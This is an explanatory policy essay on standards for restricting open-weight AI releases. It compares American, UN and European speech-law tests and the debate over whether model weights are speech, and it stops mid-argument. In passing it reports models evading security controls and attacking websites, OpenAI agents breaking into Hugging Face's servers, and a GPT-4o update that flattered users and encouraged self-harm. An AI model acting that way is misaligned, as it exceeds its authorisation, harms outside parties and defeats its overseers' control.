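# Standards for restricting the release of open-weight AI models

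## Open-weight release and the questions a standard must answer

A large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the objective the developer chose. The weights and the architecture, which is the design that fixes how the numbers combine, are enough to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a powerful one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company announced the model on 16 July and put the weights online eleven days later.

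*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components, including training data, source code, computing hardware and weights, and points out that a developer can open some and keep others closed. Many open-weight models, for example, come without their training data. Most of the argument about safety concerns the weights, because outsiders need them to use the model without the developer. A release restriction is any rule, imposed by a government or by a company on itself, that forbids, delays, licenses or sets conditions on the publication of weights.

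### What a download changes

Most people use AI as a hosted service. They type into a website, or their software sends requests to the developer's software, and the model runs on computers that the developer controls. They see the model's output but have no access to its weights.

Someone who has the weights can do a good deal more. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), a report by the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the main differences. The holder can customise the model, for instance by training it further on new data, compressing it or merging it with another. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing. The holder can also run the model on a private or rented machine without sending data to the developer, which matters to hospitals and banks. And the holder can remove the developer's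 safeguards, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer see what people do with them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could ban and report the accounts because the model ran on a system it oversaw. If these people had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, Anthropic probably would not have known.

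A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could publish a better version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, but it could not make anyone delete the old one.

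A developer cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer and the download sites can together stop further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

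Some action is still possible after a release. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which most people rent, and the NTIA report observes that legal tools such as takedown requests affect these models more than small ones. Companies that host models for others know which models they run, so they could help with monitoring. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues for prohibition on the grounds that most people would find a dangerous model hard to get or run if Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the big cloud companies had to drop it. That seems right about most people, but a ban would do less to stop those who already have a copy and their own hardware, and a determined attacker has more reason than most to have both.

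So a regulator can reverse a mistaken delay by allowing the release later, but cannot reverse a mistaken approval. This is a reason for care before release, but waiting is not always safer, because delay can also harm people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models flagged the defenders' work as an attack.

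### Misuse, accidents and models that act on their own

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to harm others. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to attack organisations in 14 countries.

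Accidents cause harm that nobody wanted, as when a clinic uses an open-weight model to suggest diagnoses and the model gets one wrong. A separate case is a model that takes harmful actions no user asked for. Ding and Anderson describe incidents of this kind at Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer of 2026, in which closed models evaded security controls and attacked outside websites.

The distinction between misuse, accidents and models acting on their own matters because misuse depends on someone else's decision to commit a crime. The question is then whether the state may stop a developer from publishing a model because of what another person might do with it. Courts know that problem well from cases about dangerous speech, where a reader acts on what an author wrote. An accident involves no such criminal, so the law of defective products looks like a better place to start. When a model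 acts on its own, the person most directly involved may be a user who asked for something harmless. A single release can carry all three risks, and a standard designed for misuse will leave the other two to other rules.

### What a release standard has to settle

By late 2026 few people on either side denied that open weights carry risks. Even the July 2026 industry letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them acknowledged the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting a ban and, as SiliconANGLE reported, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es post, a self-declared member of the open-weights camp writes that the two sides really disagree about how much risk is enough to hold a model back, and about whether holding it back makes people safer or mostly gives a few big companies more power.

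*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. In the United States, the White House's voluntary review of new models covered only closed ones, Tech Brew reported in August. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks, and Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights.

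Any such standard has to answer seven questions, and one that leaves a question open leaves the answer to whoever applies it.

- Which harms count? Cyberattacks and biological weapons are on nearly everyone's list. Scams, disinformation and sexual images made without consent are on some.
- How likely must the harm be? Somebody could misuse almost any capable tool, so bare possibility would rule out everything.
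- How soon must it come? A standard may demand that the harm be close at hand, or it may let a regulator act on a danger some years off.
- How bad must it be? Most proposals have a severity threshold, a level of harm below which nobody considers a restriction at all.
- Compared with what? What people could already do with existing models, tools and information affects how much a release adds, the quantity known as marginal risk.
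- Proved by whom? Either the developer shows that the release is safe enough or the government shows that it is too dangerous, and where the evidence is thin the side with the burden loses.
- Decided by whom? It could be the developer, an agency or a court.

The evidence is usually thin, and better effort alone will not fix that. According to the NTIA report, most research on what models can do examines models that are already public. This research provides a baseline but little information about the next model, and proof of a danger may arrive only after the weights are released. Most releases will therefore go ahead if the government bears the burden of proof, whereas many will stall if developers bear it and keep testing as they do now. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to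 open-weight models and checks 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

In practice, the developer has decided whether to release a model's weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that no outsider oversaw that judgement, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

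DeepSeek has since written its own standard, dated December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the standard's three tiers. DeepSeek may release a model that falls below the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats that open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in a risk area, the company will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is sufficiently far below its red lines. DeepSeek assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, and must test candidate models without the safeguards that its hosted service would add.

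DeepSeek's standard specifies which harms count and what a model is compared with, and it makes DeepSeek responsible for both providing the proof and making the decision. It gives much less guidance on likelihood and timing. A model can be better at hacking than its predecessors without this showing how probable an attack is or when to expect it. The bottom tier also depends on what other companies release. If a careless rival publishes a stronger model, the reference level rises, and DeepSeek can release a model without the further analysis it would have needed a month earlier. The NTIA report favours comparison with existing systems, but warns that one unsafe model in circulation does not make it wise to distribute another.

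### Speech law as a limit and as a template

Speech law enters this subject in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds federal and state governments. If publishing weights counts as speech, a US government restriction on release has to survive the tests that courts apply to speech restrictions, whether or not those tests make good AI policy. That question is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing scheme for releases would probably be upheld even if the weights are protected. Other countries have their own constitutional and treaty limits. The First Amendment does not constrain DeepSeek when it applies its own release policy, because a company's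 decision not to publish its own files is not government censorship.

Speech law can also serve as a template. Over the past century or so, American courts have worked out in some detail when the state may act against a publication because of what its readers might do. The best-known result is the incitement test of *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which the state may punish advocacy only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Likelihood and imminence correspond to two of the seven questions. Severity, which matters in other speech cases, corresponds to a third. A parliament, a standards body or a company anywhere in the world can borrow from this work without any duty to do so, but it will have to fill gaps. For example, the incitement test does not consider what the audience could have done without the speech.

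A legislature bound by the First Amendment's incitement test must apply it as the courts have defined it. One that borrows the test only as a model can change any part that does not fit, but should give reasons for the parts it keeps. For example, it might drop the imminence requirement on the ground that nobody can recall weights once they are released.

Confusing the two leads to bad inferences in both directions. If the Supreme Court held that weights are not speech, the government could restrict releases much more freely, but that would not justify doing so on weak evidence. Courts became demanding about speech partly because officials tend to overrate the dangers of what they dislike, and officials might do the same with models. Conversely, even if the incitement test suited model weights perfectly, that would be no reason to expect a court to impose it.

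### Scrutiny and prior restraint

Where the First Amendment applies, how strictly a court reviews a restriction depends on what the restriction targets and when it takes effect.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that a less restrictive rule would not work as well. Courts apply this test mainly to laws that single out speech for its content. Preventing a biological attack would surely be a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about tailoring, for example whether giving the weights to vetted researchers first would achieve as much as a ban.

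Intermediate scrutiny is more lenient than strict scrutiny and covers rules aimed at something other than the message, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume. The government's interest need only be substantial, and the rule must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. A government defending a release restriction would want this test, and would argue that it is concerned with what the file does when somebody runs it. If a court decided that weights are not speech at all, it would apply neither test, and the government would need only a rational reason for its rule, which is usually easy to find.

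A prior restraint is a government ban or licensing requirement that stops publication in advance, rather than imposing punishment or liability afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, which include any scheme for classifying AI research as secret, from administrative ones, which include licensing the release of models. Classic prior restraints are presumptively unconstitutional, and the government can justify them only by a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient toward administrative ones. The state can usually wait until a book or newspaper is published and then pursue the publisher, but once weights are released, a restriction can no longer reach every copy. If weights are speech, the restrictions most likely to work will therefore nearly always be prior restraints, which American courts distrust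 more than any other kind of speech restriction.

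## Legal tests for restricting dangerous speech

The U.S. Supreme Court developed the incitement test over fifty years, in cases against socialists, communists and a Ku Klux Klan leader. In each case, the government feared that a speaker would persuade others to break the law.

### Clear and present danger

In August 1917, with the United States at war, the Socialist Party's executive committee decided to print 15,000 leaflets against the draft and mail them to men whom exemption boards had approved for service. Charles Schenck, the party's general secretary, arranged the printing. In the leaflet, the party compared a conscript to a convict and urged readers to assert their rights, but the only step it clearly recommended was petitioning for repeal of the draft law.

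In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld Charles Schenck's conviction for conspiring to obstruct recruitment and cause insubordination by mailing a leaflet to drafted men. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that the test was whether the words, in their circumstances, created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent. He admitted that the leaflet would have been lawful in ordinary times. He inferred intent from the mailing itself, since nobody would send such a leaflet to drafted men without hoping to influence them, and he did not require proof that any of them had resisted.

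In practice, the test was less strict than the phrase suggests. That same month the Court upheld convictions for a series of newspaper articles against the war and for a single speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs. Holmes and Louis Brandeis began to dissent later in 1919, mostly because they thought the defendants were too weak to create the danger the test required.

In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Brandeis explained why the danger must be "present". Anita Whitney had helped found the Communist Labor Party in California, and the state convicted her under a law against teaching violent political change. The majority upheld the conviction on reasoning that let a state punish words merely for their bad tendency. Brandeis, joined by Holmes, rejected that reasoning but voted to uphold the conviction because Whitney had not argued at trial that there was no danger. The American Institute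 in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case* reprints his opinion and notes that some have called his standard a "time to answer" test.

Brandeis thought that a democracy works by letting people hear bad arguments and reject them. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". The state can step in only when the harm may come before there is time for that discussion. On this account, imminence matters mainly as a test of whether anything gentler than suppression could still work.

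Brandeis also required, as a separate condition, that the harm be serious. He gave the example of a society formed to teach that walkers have a moral right to cross unfenced waste land. A state could hardly make membership a felony, he wrote, even if the society's teaching were about to cause a trespass. He also wrote that a legislature's declaration that a danger existed created only a presumption, which the defendant could rebut.

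### Gravity discounted by improbability

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court moved away from Brandeis. Prosecutors had charged eleven leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The jury convicted all eleven, and ten received five years in prison.

Nobody claimed that a revolution was about to start. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* quotes Learned Hand, the appeals judge who had upheld the convictions, wondering "how long a government, having discovered such a conspiracy, must wait". He concluded that courts should weigh "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the loss of free speech needed to avoid the evil. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted the formula.

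The formula lets a graver harm justify action on a smaller chance, which seems reasonable. But it sets no separate condition about time, and Vinson said that a government need not wait until the plotters have laid their plans and are awaiting the signal. He also refused to treat the probability of success as the criterion, because even a doomed uprising does great damage, so the discount for improbability had little effect. His evidence of danger was the party's discipline and the state of the world, and he dismissed the fact that no attempt had occurred between 1945 and 1948. Oddly, in the same opinion he mocked *Schenck* for treating an "insubstantial gesture toward insubordination" as a clear and present danger.

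### Brandenburg and Hess

The modern rule came from the case of a Klan leader who invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burning a cross with no one else present but the news crew. In a speech, the leader said that if the government went on suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law much like California's, and a judge sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

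In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. The justices struck down the statute because it punished mere advocacy, and neither the indictment nor the jury instructions had narrowed it. They did not assess how dangerous the speech had been. Under the rule they announced, the state must meet four conditions.

- The speaker must direct the advocacy to producing the action. This protects people who defend violence in the abstract, and writers whose readers go further than they meant.
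- The action must be lawless. Someone who calls for a strike or a boycott is safe, however much disruption follows.
- The action must be imminent. This protects speech that opponents still have time to answer, and it stops officials from punishing people on the strength of guesses about the distant future.
- The action must be likely. This protects the ranter whom nobody follows. William O. Douglas, concurring, looked back over the earlier prosecutions and found the threats "often loud but always puny".

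*Brandenburg* adopted the imminence requirement from Brandeis's *Whitney* opinion but changed other parts of his test, so the National Constitution Center oversimplifies when it describes the decision as writing that opinion into settled law. Brandeis accepted either a real danger or an intended one, whereas the 1969 rule requires both. He also required the harm to be serious, whereas the rule covers any "lawless action" without specifying how serious it must be. The Court did not overrule *Dennis*. In a footnote, it reinterpreted that decision as an application of the new principle, which is hard to reconcile with Vinson's position in *Dennis* that the government need not wait to act.

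Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court applied the imminence requirement strictly. In May 1970 police were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, standing off the street, said loudly that they would take it "later" or "again" (the witnesses' accounts left both possible). The sheriff arrested him, and the Indiana courts found that he had intended to stir up the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court majority threw out the conviction. It held that Hess had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time", and that because he had not addressed any person or group, he had not been advocating anything in the normal sense. William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that a man shouting at an angry crowd about retaking a street could well mean soon. He also objected, with some justification,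 that the majority had simply read the facts differently from the courts below. Still, the decision makes clear that the state cannot punish a speaker for advocating illegal action at an indefinite time.

### International and European tests

Outside the United States, the law sometimes requires governments to restrict speech. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Governments can easily abuse this duty, so the UN human rights office (OHCHR) held expert workshops on which speech should be prohibited. Experts adopted the resulting document, OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), in Morocco that October.

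The six factors in the plan's threshold test are the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the statement, its extent, and the likelihood of harm. Faith4Rights (2022) stresses that a statement should meet all six before it counts as a crime. UN guidance reproduced by the Carter Center treats imminence as part of the likelihood of harm rather than as a separate condition. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 divides extent into how public the statement was, the means of spreading it, and its magnitude. The plan's intent requirement is close to the American rule. Media Defence's *Hate Speech* explains that the plan requires advocacy and incitement, "rather than mere distribution or circulation".

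A stricter but non-binding standard exists for national security. Thirty-six experts drew it up in 1995, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *The Johannesburg Principles and freedom of expression*, and UN officials often cite it. Under Principle 6 of ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996), a government may punish expression as a security threat only if it can show that the speaker intended to incite imminent violence, that violence was likely, and that the expression had "a direct and immediate connection" to the violence. It must also show that the threat is serious and that no less restrictive means would work.

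Principle 6, however, is subject to separate rules on disclosing secret information. Under Principle 15, a government may not punish a disclosure that neither harms a legitimate security interest nor is likely to, or one where the public interest in knowing the information outweighs the harm. Principle 15 does not mention intent or imminence, evidently because the drafters thought that publishing a secret and urging a riot cause harm in different ways and need different tests. Under Principle 17, once information is generally available, the public's right to know overrides any reason for stopping further publication.

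Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, for a listed aim such as national security or the prevention of crime, and only where the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that the restriction must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. The Court gives national authorities some latitude in judging both.

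*Zana v. Turkey* (1997) shows how much latitude the European Court of Human Rights can give governments to restrict speech. Mehdi Zana, a former mayor of Diyarbakır, told journalists from prison that he supported the Kurdish armed group PKK as a national liberation movement, but that he did not favour massacres and that the PKK killed women and children by mistake. The court found by twelve votes to eight that Turkey could punish him, mainly because of who he was, the national newspaper that printed his remarks, and the violence in the region at the time. He would almost certainly have won under *Brandenburg*, since he did not urge anyone to take any particular action, let alone immediately.

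Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. To judge that risk, an analyst looks at the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. A speaker with little influence may still matter a great deal if the audience is frightened. The speaker need not intend harm, because people also spread frightening rumours that they sincerely believe. The lack of an intent requirement would be alarming in a criminal statute, but Benesch offers the framework mainly as a way to anticipate violence and respond with counter-speech. Monitors in Kenya used it to track online speech around the 2013 election.

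| Test | Intent | Imminence | Likelihood | Severity | Reach | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schenck* | Needed, but inferred from the act | "Present" danger, loosely applied | Tendency is enough | A harm Congress may prevent | Only through who received it | Not a factor |
| Brandeis in *Whitney* | Either intent or real danger | Required: no time for discussion | Required | Required: a serious harm | Not a factor | Past conduct may count |
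| *Dennis* | Required by the statute | Not required | Weighed against gravity | Weighed against improbability | Not a separate factor | Discipline of the organisation counted |
| *Brandenburg* and *Hess* | Required | Required | Required | Any lawless action | Not a factor | Not a factor |
| Rabat Plan | Required | Part of likelihood | Required | High overall threshold | Required | Required |
| Johannesburg, Principle 6 | Required | Required | Required, with a direct link | Violence that threatens national security | Not a factor | Not a factor |
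| Article 10 | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Weighed in proportionality | Relevant | Relevant |
| Dangerous speech framework | Not required | Not required | An increased risk | Violence against a group | Through the medium | Influence over the audience |

### Persuasion and capability

Nearly all these tests are based on the idea that speech does harm by convincing a listener, who then decides to act. Holmes gave the classic account in a 1925 dissent that Douglas quoted in *Brandenburg*: "Every idea is an incitement", because a person who believes an idea will act on it unless another belief outweighs it or the energy to act runs out. The law treats the listener's decision as a chance to prevent harm, because other people can reach the listener first or argue back.

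Unlike speech that causes harm by persuading people, model weights can cause harm by making people more capable. Someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's network has already decided to do it. The model supplies skill the person lacked or speeds up work that would have taken months. A rebuttal does not help, because the attacker is not relying on a mistaken belief.

The distinction between persuading people to do harm and giving them the means is not always clear. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM did both when it urged its listeners to kill Tutsi and broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to kill. A model can also write messages that an extremist recruiter uses to persuade people. But a court can judge those messages under the incitement test when the recruiter sends them, and the law has to judge the model's release as the supply of a writing tool.

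Intent is the hardest element to apply to open-weight models, at least in the form that *Brandenburg* gave it. A company that publishes weights hardly ever wants the crimes that follow, and under the reasoning in *Hess* it is not advocating anything, because it addresses the whole world. Taken literally, the incitement test would therefore protect the release of a model that helped any careful amateur to make a pathogen. The Rabat Plan and Principle 6 of the Johannesburg Principles have the same problem. The Rabat Plan does not count "mere distribution" as incitement, and putting a file online is exactly that. A weaker mental element, such as knowledge of the likely misuse, might replace purpose, a question that American courts have faced in cases about crime manuals.

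The reasoning behind the imminence requirement partly applies to open-weight models, even if the term itself does not. Brandeis asked whether there was time for a remedy short of suppression. Discussion cannot remedy a dangerous capability, but software companies can repair the flaws that a model finds, and health agencies can stock treatments. A long gap between release and harm may therefore still favour publication, if somebody can use that time to prevent or reduce the harm.

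The likelihood test also works well for models, but it relies on different evidence. For a speech, a court considers the mood of the crowd and the speaker's influence over it. For a model, the evidence is what the model can do, how many people want to do that, and what else they would need. Brandeis wrote that every denunciation of a law adds something to the chance that somebody will break it, and that this cannot be enough to justify restricting speech. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of misuse does not justify restricting a model.

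The speaker's standing is mostly irrelevant to the release of a model. A respected preacher is more persuasive than an unknown one, but a model is no better at hacking because a famous company published it. Reach also matters differently. An inflammatory speech usually becomes more dangerous as its audience grows, but a single competent user may be enough to cause harm with a model that helps people make biological weapons. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of that risk, though it matters a great deal for fraud.

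Severity matters more in a standard for weights than it did in speech law, and on this point *Brandenburg* is a poorer guide than Brandeis. *Brandenburg* can do without a severity threshold because few cases meet its demanding conditions on intent and timing. A standard for weights that loosens those conditions needs something like Brandeis's requirement of serious harm, or minor abuses would justify major restrictions.

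Hand's formula makes no assumption about listeners' minds, so it can be applied to model releases without adjustment. But when it was used to test speech in *Dennis*, the feared harm was so large that almost any probability was enough to justify a restriction. People who worry about AI catastrophes also start from a very large harm, which is a reason to be suspicious of how easily the formula transfers. The audience and speaker elements of Benesch's framework do not carry over to models, for the reasons already given, but its practice of assessing risk first and considering responses other than a ban is still useful.

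The necessity and proportionality tests apply to open weights almost unchanged, because they concern the restriction rather than how the speech works. A government can fail to show that a ban on weights is needed, or can overlook a milder measure, regardless of what the model file does. The weakness of these tests, as in *Zana*, is that judges who weigh everything together can reach either result, so a developer cannot easily predict the outcome.

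Some take this to mean that the incitement test is the wrong place to start, and the case for that view is good. The rule in *Brandenburg* concerns "advocacy of the use of force or of law violation", and model weights are a file of numbers, not advocacy. American courts also do not use the test for every dangerous publication. The Supreme Court did not apply it when newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, or when it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Johannesburg Principles borrow the incitement test for speech but set a different rule for secrets. The test also gives the same answer for a harmless model and a catastrophic one, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

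Defenders of the test argue that officials tend to overrate dangers. Brandeis wrote that "Men feared witches and burned women," and dropping the intent and imminence requirements would make it easier to restrict speech in the next panic. This is a serious worry, but other safeguards can replace the two requirements, which do not fit model releases. The European and Johannesburg standards already require a government to prove a serious threat and show that milder means would fail. A rule built on these standards would still place a heavy burden of proof on a regulator who wanted to stop a release, but would not require proof that the developer hoped for a crime.

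## Whether publishing model weights counts as speech

No American court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* treated the question as open in April 2026. Lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about computer code and newer ones about social media, and they disagree about whether weights are more like code or social media.

The First Amendment can cover an activity without protecting it from every restriction. Coverage means that the government must justify a restriction to a court, and the restriction stands if the justification succeeds. A ruling that weights are speech would therefore determine how strong the government's reasons for restricting a release must be, but it would not make every release legal.

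### Computer code in the courts

The latest appellate ruling on code is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), about files for 3D-printing guns. The court reviewed three cases from around 2000 that both sides of the debate over weights also cite. Much in those cases depends on the difference between source code and object code. Source code is written in a language that programmers can read, such as Python. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs.

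In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get permission before sharing it, and the State Department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper about it. He sued, and the trial court ruled for him, holding that even object code was protected. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him on narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that source code is expressive in cryptography because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government settled. *Bernstein* is therefore not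 a precedent, although people often cite it for the slogan that code is speech.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A professor wanted to post encryption source code that he had written to show how computers work. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, and that what the code does matters only when a court applies intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules would survive that scrutiny.

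In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted the source and object code of a program for decrypting DVDs, and a federal law banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that whether code is speech depends on whom the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never speech, and what a program communicates to an ordinary user may or may not be. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, even if it is object code, because it can convey information to someone who understands it. The court still ruled against Corley, upholding the ban under intermediate scrutiny because it targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, which is not speech.

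Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working, untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who lack a gun manufacturer's licence. The company sued, and on 12 February 2026 a unanimous Third Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of its case. The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts may not assume it does, because all code is functional. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. The judges listed five factors to consider: the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

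The panel did not decide whether gun files are speech, or how strictly a court should review the New Jersey law. In its complaint, the company did not explain what most of the files were or did. The trial court had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add those facts, and they declined.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes a conflict between appeals courts. The Sixth Circuit considers code's function after accepting that code is speech, while the Third Circuit considers function before deciding whether it is. This is a party's brief, but the description is fair, since the Third Circuit openly rejected the comparison with musical scores. The company adds that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five factors two weeks later, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. The Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al.,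 Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), lists a request for New Jersey's response in September and the state's brief in opposition on 25 November. If the justices take the case, their ruling could shape the law on model weights more than anything yet written about weights.

### The argument that weights are not speech

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (April 2024). Later that year he extended it with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. Across the two articles, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

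- No human writes weights.
- No human can read them. A skilled engineer can follow the source code of a small model, but cannot say what its list of numbers means.
- Weights work as instructions to a machine, which uses them to turn an input into an output.
- A rule that restricts their release is therefore aimed at what they do, because they do not express anything.

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, but that alone proves little about whether they are speech. A photographer does not choose each dot in a picture. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom, defending First Amendment rights for AI in *AI + 1A* (2026), points out that Jackson Pollock did not know where every splash of his paint would land. Developers also shape their models deliberately. Anthropic, for example, writes a constitution, a document of values, and uses it in training. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic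 Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) bases its argument on that practice and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's planned wedding websites as pure speech even though she meant to sell them. Still, Pollock's paintings and the designer's websites were meant for people to look at, whereas a developer does not expect anyone to look at the weights. The developer can also publish its constitution whether or not it may publish the model.

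The argument therefore depends more on the premise that people cannot read model weights, which is slightly overstated. Salib and colleagues mention a group of experts who spent months, with large computing resources, beginning to work out what happens inside a medium-sized model. Such researchers need the weights, and they could argue that a developer who publishes a model is communicating with them, as one programmer communicates with another in *Corley*. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the Second Circuit did extend coverage to object code in *Corley*, so an unreadable format does not automatically rule out coverage.

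Orin Kerr, another law professor, gave the best reply to the researchers in 2000, when he criticised *Junger*. If an inventor wants to explain how a new padlock works, letting someone take it apart will teach them more than any description. By the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock is then an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. But everything conveys information about itself, including a bank robbery, so being informative cannot be enough to make something speech. The Third Circuit adopted this objection.

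Kerr's objection is stronger against weights than it was against source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, much as mathematicians write equations. Someone who studies weights runs the model, changes some of the numbers and observes the effect, which is much like taking the padlock apart. A developer could still make a stronger case than Defense Distributed did by proving that other scientists use its weights to check published findings. But most people who download a model want to run it, and a court that examined actual uses would quickly find that out.

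*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) raises a technical objection to the premise about machine instructions. It separates algorithms, which are instructions, from weights, which are data that the algorithms work on. This is correct, since a weights file contains no commands and does nothing until separate software loads it. But Defense Distributed made a similar argument about its gun files, calling them "mere information stores", and the Third Circuit was not persuaded that this made them speech. The same software can run a harmless model or a dangerous one depending on the weights, so a court concerned with function would seem to have little reason to consider only the software.

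Rozenshtein overstates his case in one sentence, when he writes that weights function "solely" as machine instructions. Elsewhere he says "primarily", which is easier to defend. He accepts that weights resemble scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, in some respects, but answers that people seldom use weights to describe anything.

The conclusion that a release rule targets function is stronger for some dangers than for others. A government that restricts a model because it can break into computer networks by itself is worried about what software does to other software. But a model that explains how to make a pathogen leads to harm only after a person reads and understands the explanation, so a rule against it is partly a rule about what people may read. In *Holder*, the case about training terrorist groups, the government also claimed that its ban regulated conduct. The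 Supreme Court answered that the plaintiffs' conduct consisted of communicating, and it applied a more demanding test, although it upheld the ban.

### The argument that weights are speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, thinks courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at large language models. Engineers select and weight a large body of human writing to train these models, and their choices affect how a model represents the world. Training encodes that writing in the weights. The law already protects people who select and arrange the speech of others, such as newspaper editors. Paradis argues that if the writing and the editing are both speech, the resulting model should get at least as much protection as they do.

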